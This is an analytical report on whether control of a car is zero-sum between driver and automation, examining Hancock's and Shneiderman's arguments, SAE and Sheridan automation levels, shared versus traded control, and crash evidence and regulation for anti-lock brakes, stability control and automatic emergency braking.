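# Is control zero-sum between driver and automation? The case for shared control in driving

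## The claim that control of a car is not zero-sum

Driving automation is hardware and software that do some or all of the driving for a sustained period. It ranges from cruise control that keeps a set distance from the car ahead to driverless taxis. Engineers, regulators and journalists usually sort these systems on a scale from 0 to 5 published by SAE International, an engineering standards body. The scale suggests that the higher the number, the more the machine drives and the less the person does. On this view control is zero-sum, meaning that driver and automation divide a fixed amount of it and one gains only what the other loses.

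The psychologist Peter Hancock thinks it is a fallacy to treat control as zero-sum between driver and automation. In *Driving Into the Future*, Hancock (2020) finds this assumption in the SAE levels and considers it all the more insidious because nobody states it. Hancock sees "no necessary reason" why the control of both parties could not expand together, giving a sum greater than zero. That requires people to think of the technology as a team-mate that coordinates with the human on a joint task, rather than a surrogate that replaces the driver. Hancock also argues that the fallacy persists only if one thinks in terms of "monetary vehicle control", an evident misprint for momentary control, meaning the second-by-second steering, braking and accelerating of one vehicle. Hancock expects a vision of "mutuality and sharing" to emerge once people consider transportation more broadly, with its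 many demands.

The passage is a single paragraph with no worked example and no measure of control. For support, Hancock cites other critics of the assumption, chiefly the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, who proposed measuring human control and automation separately. The paragraph also combines two independent moves, so evidence for one is not evidence for the other. A steering wheel that driver and motor turn together could count as a team-mate, but it involves only momentary control. If a fleet of driverless taxis eased congestion, it would benefit travelers across a city even though every car in it was a surrogate.

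### What else Hancock expects

Most of the article is about the disappearance of the human driver. Hancock predicts that driving will dwindle to a few places where enthusiasts keep it up, much as hobbyists now run steam trains. Professional transport will change first, because the pressure to optimize is strongest there, and private motoring will follow. In Hancock's history of transport, animal power first replaced human muscle, and artificial power then replaced animals. In the current wave, people hand control of their movement to a "computational surrogate". The zero-sum passage was meant to displace this same conception of technology.

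Hancock also describes the near future in zero-sum terms. In the transition through Levels 2 to 4, control passes from the human to the automation "in a form of zero-sum way". So the article treats zero-sum control as a fallacy on one page and as a fair description of current practice on the next. The two statements are compatible if the first is about what is possible and the second is about what the industry is doing, and the phrase "no necessary reason" fits that reading. Read this way, the claim that control is not zero-sum is weaker than its tone suggests, but easier to test. A single sound case of joint gain would establish it, though it would not show how common such cases are.

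A partnership is worth having only if the human contributes something, and Hancock says more about that contribution. Americans suffered 1.13 road deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 2018, a low rate given how many chances there are to collide in each mile. Hancock suggests that counting all the non-collisions would put human reliability well above 99.9999 percent, but this figure is a guess, since Hancock does not do the calculation. A table in the article then compares the strengths and weaknesses of human drivers with those of automation, but it has no column for the two working together.

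The closest thing to a concrete design for cooperation is "command by negation", which is familiar from aviation. The automation announces that it is taking command, and the driver has to respond only if they object. Hancock doubts that even this would work for long on the road, because emergencies there leave too little time.

The same article raises a difficulty for the claim that control is mutual across transport as a whole, because Hancock fears that travelers will lose a good deal of privacy and personal freedom at that scale. Hancock expects automated vehicles to belong to an integrated system that must track where each one comes from, where it is going and when. Such a system would make it harder to escape after a robbery or to organize a surprise party.

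### The six levels

The scale that Hancock criticizes first appeared in 2014 as SAE standard J3016. The current edition, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), has new short descriptions of the levels, with a warning that these are not the definitions. The table paraphrases these descriptions beside the older names, which come from the previous edition, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions* (2021). Most of the table's examples come from that edition's counterpart, ISO/SAE International's *Taxonomy and definitions* (2021), published jointly with the International Organization for Standardization.

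| Level | Name in the 2021 edition | Division of work, after the 2026 wording | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | The person does all the driving | A car in which the driver steers and sets the speed throughout |
| 1 | Driver assistance | The system supports steering or speed; the driver supervises continually and intervenes when necessary | Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a distance from the car ahead |
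| 2 | Partial driving automation | The system supports steering and speed; the driver supervises continually and intervenes when necessary | A highway system that holds the lane and the distance |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | The system drives under defined conditions; a person must drive after an alert or an evident vehicle malfunction | A traffic-jam system for freeways |
| 4 | High driving automation | The system drives under defined conditions and needs no human driving to reduce risk | A driverless taxi within a fixed part of a city |
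| 5 | Full driving automation | The system drives under all conditions in which humans can | A car that its owner sends to the airport to collect relatives |

Waymo's driverless cars are at Level 4, according to *If Waymo Cars Are Level 4 Automation...* (Božović, 2026), an explainer for general readers. The question of control also matters at lower levels of automation, in cars the public can buy. *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety* (Global Times) cites ministry data showing a 70.5 percent penetration rate for Level 2 systems in Chinese passenger vehicles.

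The driver's role changes most sharply in the fallback, the response when the system fails or leaves the conditions it was designed for. At Levels 1 and 2, the driver resumes the whole task. A Level 3 system issues a request for a person to take over and, according to ISO/SAE International, can keep driving for at least several seconds afterwards. At Levels 4 and 5, the system must bring the car to a safe state by itself. Its designers may let a person step in, or may prevent this to reduce the risk of a crash.

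People often misunderstand two conventions behind the levels. A level applies to the feature in use at a given moment, so one car can operate at Level 2 on a highway and at Level 0 on a side street ten minutes later. The levels also describe expected roles, regardless of what people actually do. SAE International explains that a driver who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control still has the role of driver but is neglecting it.

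The scale's levels record which parts of the driving task fall to the person and which to the system. Officially, they do not measure control, which the 2021 edition lists among its deprecated terms. Dividing the task this way can still make control look zero-sum, since any subtask given to the system is taken from the driver. But the total number of subtasks is not fixed, because at Levels 1 and 2 the driver must also supervise the automation, a job that does not exist in an ordinary car.

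Hancock's complaint about how the levels are used is stronger than the complaint about their content. Hancock argues that a description has become a design plan, and that the numbers suggest equal steps toward a top level that everyone ought to want. SAE International intended the levels to be "descriptive and informative rather than normative", but also to help lawmakers settle the scope of their rules. Lawmakers have used them this way. China's new safety standard, which becomes mandatory in July 2027, applies to Level 3 and Level 4 systems by name, Global Times reports. The categories therefore shape what carmakers must build and test, but this does not show that they push carmakers up the scale, or that a different scale would have produced more cooperative cars.

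*SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024), a tenth-anniversary review, describes how SAE's terminology began with technical terms and later expanded to recognize human roles. The 2021 revision added terms for remote support, in which people assist a vehicle from elsewhere, according to SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021).

Hancock objects that Level 0 was never really free of automation, because cars had plenty of it long before the scale existed. SAE International, however, counts only systems that drive on a sustained basis. It leaves out electronic stability control and automatic emergency braking, which step in briefly during a hazard and don't change the driver's role. This exclusion is important to the argument about control because these systems have no effect on the level, however much they add to what the driver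 can make the car do.

### Three layers of driving

Researchers commonly sort driving decisions into three layers by timescale, a scheme familiar from J. A. Michon's 1985 chapter on models of driver behavior. The strategic layer covers whether, when and where to travel. The tactical layer covers maneuvers, such as overtaking a truck or letting another car merge. The operational layer, which is momentary control in Hancock's sense, covers the small movements of the wheel and pedals that carry out the maneuver.

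ISO/SAE International map the levels onto this scheme. Level 1 automates part of the operational layer, either steering or speed. Level 2 automates both, along with the limited object detection they require. From Level 3 upward, the system performs the operational and tactical layers in full. The scale doesn't cover the strategic layer, so even a Level 5 rating doesn't specify who chose the destination.

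The passenger in a driverless taxi has thus given up steering and choosing the lane but still decides where to go. Someone who cannot drive may gain control at the strategic layer, because they can now make trips that were impossible before. But a person who loves driving loses control at the other two layers and gains none at the strategic one. Hancock's worry about freedom also belongs to the strategic layer, since it concerns who knows about journeys and who can restrict them. A claim that "the human" has gained or lost control is therefore vague unless it specifies the layer.

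### Sharing control and trading it

The terms "shared control" and "traded control" are older than the SAE scale. They come from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of machines that people operate at a distance, and have since passed into research on cars. A human and a computer share control when they work on the same task at the same time, and trade control when they work on it at different times. Hancock prefers the idea of sharing and dislikes the SAE levels, but credits Thomas Sheridan with much of the thinking behind those levels too, by way of an earlier ten-level scale.

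De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022), in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, complain that even specialists use "shared control" for any arrangement in which imperfect automation still needs a person. In many of these, the automation executes the task while the person watches, which is traded control. They adopt a stricter definition, under which the human and the automation act on the same task together in one continuous cycle of perceiving and acting, and either could perform it alone under the right conditions. A warning light doesn't qualify because the person still decides and acts. The computers that stabilize some military aircraft don't qualify either, because they make rapid corrections that no pilot could make, so pilot and computer work at the same time but on different tasks.

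A car can use different kinds of control for steering and speed. In one of de Winter and colleagues' examples, a motor applies guiding forces to the steering wheel while the driver also steers, so steering is shared. The driver handles the speed alone, so speed is manual. If the driver switches on adaptive cruise control, steering stays shared and speed becomes traded. With an accelerator pedal that pushes back against the foot, speed is shared too. The wheel and the pedal are examples of haptic shared control, in which both parties apply force to the same device and each force can be felt through it.

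Emergency braking counts as traded control in this vocabulary because the system automatically takes over the brakes and can override the driver. It does not count as driving automation on the SAE scale. The first classification is based on timing and the second on sustained roles, and neither measures how much a driver can get done.

### Four things "zero-sum" can mean

Hancock's claim is hard to assess partly because "control" and "zero-sum" each have more than one sense. It helps to separate four readings of the claim. This division is the report's own, not one made by Hancock or SAE International.

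The most literal reading concerns *shares of input* to one control at one moment. In some forms of shared control a computer blends the driver's command with its own before anything reaches the wheels. Suppose it takes a weighted average:

u = (1 − w)d + wa

The car's steering angle is u = (1 − w)d + wa, where d is the angle the driver requests, a is the automation's input, and w is the automation's weight, a number between 0 and 1. If the driver requests 10 degrees to the left and the automation's input is straight ahead, the car steers 7 degrees to the left when w is 0.3 and 5 degrees when w is 0.5. The two weights add up to one, so the driver loses whatever weight the automation gains. The weights express control authority, which is how much one party's input counts when the inputs differ, as when a driver swerves around a pothole while a lane-keeping system steers back toward the middle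 of the lane. When both inputs are 10 degrees, the car steers 10 degrees whatever the weights are.

On a second reading, control means *each party's ability to achieve its goal*, which for the automation is the target its designers set. A driver crossing a windy bridge, for example, might have a steering system that helps cancel the gusts. If the car holds its lane better than either could manage alone, both have gained control in this sense, so it need not be zero-sum.

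The driver and the automation can also both lose control. Hancock describes how this could happen in arguing against Levels 2 and 3. The driver becomes a passive monitor, a role people perform badly because they respond more slowly and miss more signals as time passes. When the automation reaches its limits, the driver has too little time to recover control, and for those seconds neither can reliably keep the car safe. This case is not zero-sum either, because the automation does not gain the control that the driver loses, so control can be non-zero-sum without benefiting both.

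A third reading, *opposed interests*, comes from game theory, where the term "zero-sum" originated. In a zero-sum game, the players' payoffs always add up to zero, so one player's gain is an equal loss for the other. A driver who wants to exceed the speed limit in a car that cuts engine power at the limit is in roughly this kind of conflict. Even this conflict is not strictly zero-sum, because a crash would be bad for both the driver and whoever required the limiter.

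Driver and automation can have the same interests but give opposing inputs. For example, both may aim to avoid a stalled truck, the driver by steering 10 degrees left and the automation by steering 10 degrees right. With equal weights, the formula above gives an angle of zero, and the car drives into the truck.

The last reading concerns *shares of responsibility*. If a court divides the fault for a crash into percentages, they add up to 100, so a larger share for the carmaker means a smaller one for the driver. For example, according to City News Service's *New China Standards on Smart Driving Focus on Safety, Liability*, carmakers in China often escaped blame by arguing that the feature was only an assistant and the driver had not paid attention, but under the new standards they will bear some of the legal responsibility at Level 3.

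A carmaker can acquire a duty to validate its software while the driver keeps the duty to take over on request, so duties do not divide up like percentages of fault. A person can also be responsible without providing input. Under SAE's definition of roles, an inattentive driver at Level 2 remains the driver even while the system does all the steering.

If Hancock's claim were about shares of input, it would be false, and Hancock comes close to granting this by confining the fallacy to momentary control. The claim is more plausible if it is about the ability to get things done. But then Hancock may not need to appeal to transport at large, because steadying a car on a windy bridge is already a case of momentary control. The larger scale also makes it less clear who the parties are than it is with one driver and one machine. Across a transport system, the gains may go to fleet operators, other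 road users or people who could never drive, and the person who gave up the wheel may not be among them.

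## Shneiderman's proposal to measure human control and automation separately

Hancock relies mainly on Ben Shneiderman to argue against the zero-sum view. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Shneiderman (2020) argues that designers have long pictured human control and computer automation as two ends of one line, so that more of one means less of the other. Shneiderman proposes plotting them on separate axes and says designers should often aim for high levels of both. The article covers computer systems in general, from recommender systems to pacemakers, but discusses cars throughout. Hancock can use only part of the argument because Shneiderman rejects the idea of machines as team-mates.

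### The ten levels

The line that Shneiderman attacks goes back to Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 study of undersea machines, the same work that distinguished sharing control from trading it. The study contained a three-page table of levels of automation, which later authors usually condense to ten short entries:

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person makes every decision and takes every action |
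| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto before it acts |
| 7 | Acts, then necessarily informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the person |

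Hancock's "command by negation" belongs at level 6.

Of the ten levels, 2 to 4 differ in the number of options, 5 and 6 in the form of consent, and 7 to 9 only in what the person learns afterward. But each step up narrows the person's part in a decision, so the trade-off between human control and automation follows from how the levels are defined, not from studies of machines.

According to the textbook *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan and Verplank wanted to counter the popular notion that a system was either automated or not, and they never intended their list as guidance for designers. Many people still used it that way. Shneiderman quotes Sheridan's remark from 2000 that others had taken the levels more seriously than expected, and admits that he repeated the one-dimensional picture in a textbook. A refinement published in 2000 split automation into four stages: acquiring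 information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A collision warning, for example, automates the early stages and leaves the action to the driver. Shneiderman thinks even this version kept full automation as the underlying goal.

### Two axes and four quadrants

On Shneiderman's chart, automation increases from left to right and human control from bottom to top. Shneiderman fills the four quadrants with everyday examples, then describes a design in each quadrant for one task, pain relief in a hospital.

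| Human control | Automation | Shneiderman's examples | Pain-relief design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Clocks, mousetraps, land mines | A drip that delivers a fixed amount |
| High | Low | Riding a bicycle, playing the piano, baking | A trigger that the patient squeezes for a dose, with a lockout of 6 to 10 minutes |
| Low | High | Airbags, pacemakers, anti-lock brakes | A machine that chooses doses from sensor data and the time of day |
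| High | High | Digital cameras, elevators, thermostats | A trigger combined with sensors and machine learning that choose a suitable dose |

Shneiderman reserves the combination of high human control and high automation for complex, poorly understood tasks in changing conditions. A phone camera is perhaps the clearest example. It adjusts the aperture and focus and compensates for shaking hands, while the photographer previews the picture on the screen and can touch the point that should be in focus. The combination does not suit an airbag, which has to inflate before anyone could decide, or a piano, which people play for the satisfaction of doing it themselves.

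The chart also has a danger zone at the far end of each axis. Shneiderman's example of excessive automation is MCAS, the flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX. It depended on a single sensor, the manual did not describe it, and pilots had no training in how to override it. Excessive human control lets people make deadly mistakes. Guards can prevent such mistakes by removing an option. An ignition interlock tests a driver's breath and keeps a drunk driver from starting the car, and a jet's reverse thrusters engage only once a gauge in the landing gear shows that the plane is on the ground.

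These guards are hard to reconcile with an argument against trade-offs. The interlock works by taking away the driver's power to start the car, so the machine gains exactly the control that the driver loses. This trade-off may be well worth making.

### Where the cars go

Shneiderman places cars from three dates on the chart. A car from 1980 has modest automation and high human control. A self-driving car of 2020 has high automation but inadequate human control. The goal for 2040 is a self-driving car with high levels of both.

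Shneiderman does not say what the person inside the 2040 car would be able to do. The article describes gradual improvements in collision avoidance and similar features that reduce the need for driver control. Regional centers modeled on air traffic control would manage the flow of thousands of cars, track near misses and change road speeds to suit the weather. In *Human-Centered AI*, a later essay in Issues in Science and Technology, Shneiderman calls for "safety-first cars" with better user interfaces, followed by communication between vehicles and advanced highway management centers.

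Much of the human control in this future would therefore belong to people in a control room, and the person in the car could have less than a driver had in 1980. The chart combines all these people on one vertical axis, so a high score could hide a transfer of control from drivers to traffic managers. Hancock's appeal to transport as a whole has the same weakness.

Shneiderman counts elevators as a success because passengers choose a floor, watch their progress and arrive safely. A passenger in a driverless taxi does much the same with a destination, yet he considers human control in self-driving cars inadequate. The difference may be that elevator shafts are standardized, while streets have snow, construction zones and police officers directing traffic. But then the vertical axis represents whether people have *enough* control for the task rather than how much they have, and two passengers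 with the same powers could be placed at different heights on the chart.

### Does a second axis show independence?

Plotting two quantities on perpendicular axes shows only that someone has chosen to consider them separately. The quantities may still be correlated, as people's height and weight are.

Suppose H is human control and A is automation, each on a scale from 0 to 1. In its simplest form, the zero-sum view is that H + A = 1 for every system, so all systems lie on a line sloping down from top left to bottom right. A camera at H = 0.9 and A = 0.9 would refute this. So would a mousetrap at H = 0.1 and A = 0.1, though that example has little bearing on drivers and automation.

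These numbers are invented, because Shneiderman gives no way to calculate real ones. Without units, the sum of human control and automation has no meaning, and we can only rank systems on each axis. The zero-sum view then becomes the claim that the more automated of two systems always ranks lower on human control. An informative counterexample would be two designs for the same task, one of which ranks higher on both axes.

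The pain-relief designs come closest to this. With the plain trigger, the patient controls the amount and frequency of the drug within safety limits. Adding sensors and machine learning increases automation, and the machine then sets the dose. This leaves the patient with less control over the drug, though perhaps more over their pain.

Even a perfect example would show only that high control and high automation can coexist. It would not show that they are independent, meaning that adding automation to a design has no tendency to reduce control. Similarly, a modern car can be both more powerful and more fuel-efficient than an old one, even though engineers tuning any particular engine still give up some power for efficiency. Coexistence is enough for Hancock's claim, but a carmaker deciding whether to add a feature needs to know how much control, if any, the driver would lose, which requires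 measuring control.

Shneiderman concedes the point and calls objective measures of control and autonomy, tied to diverse tasks, an important direction for research. Later the same year, in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence: Three Fresh Ideas* (2020), he expects some people to challenge the framework, others to refine it, and research to validate it.

### Control over the device and control over the car

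Measuring control is difficult because Shneiderman uses the word in two senses. He lists anti-lock brakes, which keep the wheels from locking under hard braking, with airbags as devices that leave no time for human control. He puts automatic transmissions and skid control in the same low-control quadrant. Several pages later, he includes anti-lock brakes and automatic transmissions among his examples of high control combined with high automation, and writes that anti-lock brakes "enable drivers to maintain traction".

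Each placement is reasonable. The driver has little control over the device because they cannot direct its rapid corrections, but they have more control over the car because they are better able to make it go where they want. These are the first two meanings of control from the previous section, share of input and ability to achieve a goal. Switching between them makes the high-high quadrant much easier to fill.

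Suppose that a driver on a windy bridge strays 40 centimeters from the middle of the lane when steering unaided, and 20 centimeters with a steering system whose weight in the blending formula is 0.3. (These figures are also invented.) The system halves the error but reduces the driver's influence over the wheels from 1 to 0.7. A researcher would therefore report less control if they measured it by influence, but more if they measured it by accuracy.

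Asking drivers how much control they feel would not establish how much they have, because automation can give its operator a false sense of power. Shneiderman comes close to using felt control as the measure when he observes that users of elevators and cameras think of themselves as operating these devices in ways that give them control.

The automation axis needs a measure too. Skid control is highly automated on Shneiderman's chart, but the SAE scale does not count it as automation.

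### Sheridan's objection, and a defense of the levels

Thomas Sheridan (1995) had questioned the ideal 25 years earlier in *Human centered automation*. He asked whether the phrase was an oxymoron or common sense, and observed that it was fashionable but had no precise, commonly understood meaning. Its supporters wanted a human to monitor the automation, supervise it and step in when it failed, but it was already evident that people might not perform these roles well. A person who performs them poorly can have full authority over a highly automated system and still be unable to use that authority when it matters.

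Other versions of the ideal also have difficulties. Keeping a human in the control loop does not work for fast processes, because people cannot follow changes faster than about one cycle per second. Giving a human the last word is not always safest either. In *Situation-Adaptive Responsibility Allocation for Human-Centered Automation*, Inagaki (1995) used a probabilistic model in which the human may distrust a computer's warnings or misjudge the situation, and showed that insisting on human control as a fixed principle is unwise.

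Shneiderman can accept Inagaki's result, since airbags and other fast-acting devices are already under computer control in the chart. Sheridan's point about monitoring is harder to answer. Shneiderman lists it among the remaining difficult questions, noting that people struggle to stay vigilant when they have less to do and may lose the skills they need if the automation fails. The objection is stronger for cars than for the cameras and thermostats that Shneiderman holds up as models, because a photographer can usually retake a badly focused picture, but a driver who notices too late that the automation has missed a truck cannot try again.

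Sheridan's later work suggests a pair of quantities that are easier to measure. Sheridan (2011), in *Adaptive Automation, Level of Automation, Allocation Authority, Supervisory Control, and Adaptive Control*, distinguishes the level of automation from the authority to allocate tasks between human and machine. A driver who can switch adaptive cruise control on and off at will has this authority even while the system sets the speed. An observer could establish this by checking who can switch which functions, and when.

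Another defense of the SAE levels is that they only describe who does what, so they can't involve the zero-sum fallacy. Shneiderman's charge that SAE adopted an "unnecessary trade-off" also rests partly on a loose paraphrase. His table describes the driver at Level 2 as disengaged from physically operating the car, with hands off the wheel and foot off the pedal, but omits the constant supervision that SAE requires.

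The defense succeeds for the text of the standard, but designers cannot tell from a description of roles how well people will perform in them. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to a researcher who hoped to repair such frameworks, doubt that levels of automation predict human performance well enough to guide design. The same doubt applies to Shneiderman's chart until someone shows that a system's position on it predicts human performance.

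### The chart in recent work

Authors writing in 2025 and 2026 have mostly adopted the chart as a design principle, but the measures Shneiderman asked for have been slow to appear. Xu (2026), in the handbook chapter *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, credits Shneiderman with breaking a "false trade-off" but describes the horizontal axis as the degree of AI autonomy rather than automation, which changes the claim. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, use "automation" for fixed rules that perform predefined tasks, and "autonomy" for AI that can perform a task in a given setting without human intervention. A photographer can overrule a highly automated autofocus in every shot. It is harder to see how a person could have continuous control over a system defined by its ability to work without human intervention, though Liu and Xu insist that humans must retain authority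 over it.

Liu and Xu also divide up tasks differently from Shneiderman. They would let AI decide freely in low-risk, routine matters, but in high-risk ones it would only support humans, who would make the final decision. Shneiderman lets the computer act alone when a human has no time to respond, even if the stakes are high. If engineers applied Liu and Xu's rule strictly to cars, a human would have to make the final decision even in emergencies that leave no time for it.

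Their chapter does suggest testing for control by asking whether a human's choice actually affects the outcome. If a doctor disputes a diagnostic system's conclusion, the doctor must be able to change it, and the change must take effect. A researcher could test a car the same way by having the driver steer against a lane-keeping system and recording where the car goes. This would measure the driver's influence, but not whether the driver benefited from it.

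Without an agreed measure, researchers already disagree about where the same tool belongs on the two axes. Tong (2026), in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, calls the axes independent and puts a word processor with a spell-checker at low automation and low control. Shneiderman had cited spell-checking as a task that designers carefully set up to preserve user control. Tong also reports evidence against the assumption that combining high control with high automation improves performance. In judgment and decision tasks, people working with AI tended to do worse than the AI alone, although the combination did better at creating content and formulating problems. These findings show that keeping a person in charge of capable automation can make the result worse, but they are not evidence about driving.

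*Rethinking Generative AI Literacy* (2026), a framework for training schoolteachers, also treats human control and automation as independent axes. It recommends high levels of both, with the teacher keeping control over consequential decisions. This condition would still allow the machine to control minor ones.

*Cognitive Agency Surrender* (2026) calls the zero-sum view a fallacy and proposes a chart with different axes. One is how much decision-making people delegate to AI. The other is how much friction they meet, meaning deliberate obstacles that make them weigh the AI's conclusions. Friction is easier to observe than control, but although it is meant to keep people engaged, it doesn't prove that they are. A car that required its driver to confirm every lane change would add friction, but the driver might still press the button without looking.

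## Anti-lock brakes, stability control and emergency braking

Anti-lock brakes, which appear in two quadrants of Shneiderman's chart, are among the systems that stay idle on most journeys and act only near the limits of the car or its driver. These systems are good test cases for Hancock's claim because physics determines much of what the driver gains or loses, and crash data on the older ones cover many years. Anti-lock brakes and electronic stability control override one of the driver's inputs so that another works. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) and intelligent speed assistance (ISA), which warns of speeding or limits it, can act against what the driver is trying to do.

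The table shows the rules at the end of 2026. Its dates for speed assistance come from the European Road Safety Charter's *Intelligent speed assistance (ISA) set to become mandatory across Europe*. The American dates for emergency braking come from *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, a press release from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator.

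| System | When it acts | Can the driver overrule it? | EU | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-lock brakes | A wheel is about to lock under braking | Not during the stop | In practice on every new car, because stability control builds on them | The same |
| Stability control | The car turns more or less than the steering wheel requests | Many cars have an off switch, but the system returns at the next start | Mandatory on all new cars since 2014 | Mandatory on all new light vehicles since September 2011 |
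| Emergency braking | A collision is imminent and the driver has not braked enough | EU: yes, and the driver can switch it off. US: the new rule bans a dedicated off switch | Mandatory on all new cars since 2024; since July 2026 it must also respond to pedestrians and cyclists | Mandatory from September 2029, or from 2031 if a proposal of November 2026 becomes final |
| Speed assistance | The car exceeds the speed limit | EU: yes. US: depends on the state program | Mandatory on all new cars since July 2024 | No federal requirement; some states order limiters for convicted speeders |

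### Anti-lock brakes

A tire has a limited total grip, which can go toward slowing the car, turning it, or some of each. Engineers draw the limit as a friction circle, with braking on one axis and sideways force on the other. Suppose the tires can accelerate a car by at most 8 meters per second squared in any horizontal direction. If b is the braking and s the sideways acceleration, then:

b² + s² ≤ 8²

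A driver who brakes at the full 8 m/s² has no grip left for turning. Braking at 6.4 m/s² instead leaves up to 4.8 m/s² for turning, which is enough to move the car 2.4 meters sideways in one second, more than the width of most cars.

Locking the wheels is worse than braking at the limit. A rolling tire can push the car sideways because it resists sliding across its rolling direction. When a tire locks, friction only opposes the slide, so the car carries on in a straight line however far the driver turns the steering wheel.

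Anti-lock brakes compare the speeds of the wheels. When one slows down much faster than the car could, a computer lowers the pressure in its brake until the wheel turns freely again, then raises the pressure, and repeats this many times a second. The driver has pressed the pedal for full braking and gets slightly less, so the driver's authority over the brakes falls. But the steering wheel, which had no effect a moment earlier, works again. On gravel or fresh snow, though, a car with anti-lock brakes may need more distance to stop than one without them, because a locked wheel digs in and piles up material in front of it.

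Crash records show a smaller benefit from anti-lock brakes than the physics might suggest. Charles Kahane and Jennifer Dang evaluated the brakes for NHTSA in 2009, using US records from 1995 to 2007. They found that anti-lock brakes reduced nonfatal crashes in cars by 6 percent overall but had close to zero net effect on fatal crashes. Cars with the system had 13 percent fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians and 12 percent fewer fatal collisions with other vehicles on wet roads, but 9 percent more fatal crashes in which the car ran off the road. One possible reason is that frightened drivers often brake and swerve at the same time, and a car that can still steer will follow the swerve into a ditch or a tree.

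Another possibility is that drivers drove harder because they had better brakes. In the 1980s, M. Aschenbrenner and B. Biehl followed a fleet of Munich taxis for three years. The taxis were identical except that only some had anti-lock brakes. Those with anti-lock brakes had no fewer accidents. Hidden accelerometers recorded more extreme braking in them, and observers posing as passengers noted sharper turns and less careful lane-keeping.

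Researchers call this behavioral adaptation. De Winter and colleagues describe it as a behavioral effect that offsets the engineering effect, and give the example of ships that sailed faster through busy waters once they had radar. The taxi drivers arguably did gain control, in that they were better able to do what they wanted, which was to drive more aggressively. A gain in control therefore may not improve safety or show up in crash counts.

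### Stability control

Stability control uses the same brake hardware to deal with skids. One sensor measures the angle of the steering wheel, and others measure the speed of each wheel and how quickly the car is rotating. A computer uses the steering angle and the car's speed to work out how quickly the car would be rotating if it were following the driver's steering.

Suppose a car enters a curve with a radius of 80 meters at 20 meters per second, or 72 kilometers per hour. To follow the curve, it must rotate by about 14 degrees per second. If the sensor shows 20 degrees per second, the rear is sliding outward and the car is starting to spin. The system brakes the outer front wheel, and the drag on that side turns the nose back toward the outside of the curve. If the sensor shows only 9, the front is sliding wide, and the system brakes the inner rear wheel to pull the nose inward. It can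 also cut engine power.

The driver has not touched the brake in either case, and may even be pressing the accelerator. The system overrides the driver's control of speed so that the car goes where the driver steers. But it cannot exceed the friction circle. With the grip assumed above, no car could take this curve faster than about 25 meters per second, or 91 kilometers per hour. Above that speed, the system can only slow the car while it runs wide.

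The crash records for stability control are much more encouraging. In 2010 Charles Farmer of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, compared fatal crash rates for the same models before and after stability control became standard equipment. Comparing each model with itself matters because people who choose optional safety equipment may already be more careful drivers. Stability control reduced the risk of being in a fatal crash by 33 percent. The reduction was 49 percent for single-vehicle crashes, where skids are most common, and 20 percent for crashes with several vehicles.

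These figures already include the effect of any extra risks that drivers took because they had the system, so adaptation evidently did not cancel the benefit. Perhaps drivers have less opportunity to adapt to stability control because many drive for years without noticing it, whereas anyone who brakes hard on a wet road can feel anti-lock brakes working through the pedal.

Hancock's claim needs only one sound case of joint gain, and stability control is a good candidate. The system is designed to make the car follow the steering wheel, so it can work only while the driver supplies a direction. With its help, the driver can hold a line through a slippery curve that they would otherwise have lost. Both gains occur within the momentary control of one vehicle, where Hancock thought the zero-sum picture was hardest to escape.

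### Automatic emergency braking

Stability control works toward a goal set by the driver's steering, but the goal of emergency braking is built into the system. An emergency braking system uses cameras, radar or both to detect an obstacle, and brakes if the driver does not. For an inattentive driver this has no downside, because they would have braked if they had seen the obstacle. But if a driver has seen the obstacle and plans to steer around it, the braking may override that plan.

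How often the driver and the system conflict depends on how early the system brakes. In the debate with de Winter, David Abbink gives a typical threshold of 0.8 seconds before impact. If a car approaching a stopped truck at 80 kilometers per hour starts braking at that point, again at 8 meters per second squared, it will still hit the truck at about 52 kilometers per hour. To avoid the truck, it must start braking about 1.4 seconds before impact, and a little earlier in practice because brakes take time to build up force. In that extra time, an alert driver could still have steered into the next lane. Requiring the system to avoid more crashes therefore tends to make it overrule drivers more often when they had the situation under control.

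The American rule, as set out in NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), requires systems to operate at speeds up to about 145 kilometers per hour for vehicles ahead and 73 for pedestrians. In track tests at up to 100 kilometers per hour, the car must not touch the target. Carmakers asked NHTSA to allow contact at low speed, and the agency refused.

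Volkswagen and the industry's main lobby group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, also asked for an off switch for situations where emergency braking might be unwelcome, including racetracks, parades, off-road driving and support cars in cycling races. NHTSA answered that cars could deactivate the system automatically where necessary, and that drivers could still select modes, such as one for towing, that also switch it off. The rule bans only a control whose sole purpose is to deactivate the system, with an exception for law enforcement.

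Volkswagen supported its request with data from Europe, where a UN regulation allows manual deactivation. Drivers had switched the system off more than ten times in only 0.2 percent of more than 30,000 cars, which made over 12 million trips. NHTSA was not persuaded, because American roads and drivers differ from Europe's. The figures suggest that an off switch would reduce safety only slightly, but also that few drivers would miss it. It is also odd that the US lets drivers switch off stability control, which helps the car follow their steering, but not emergency braking, which can contradict them. NHTSA bases its reasoning on safety and does not treat the driver's authority as worth protecting for its own sake.

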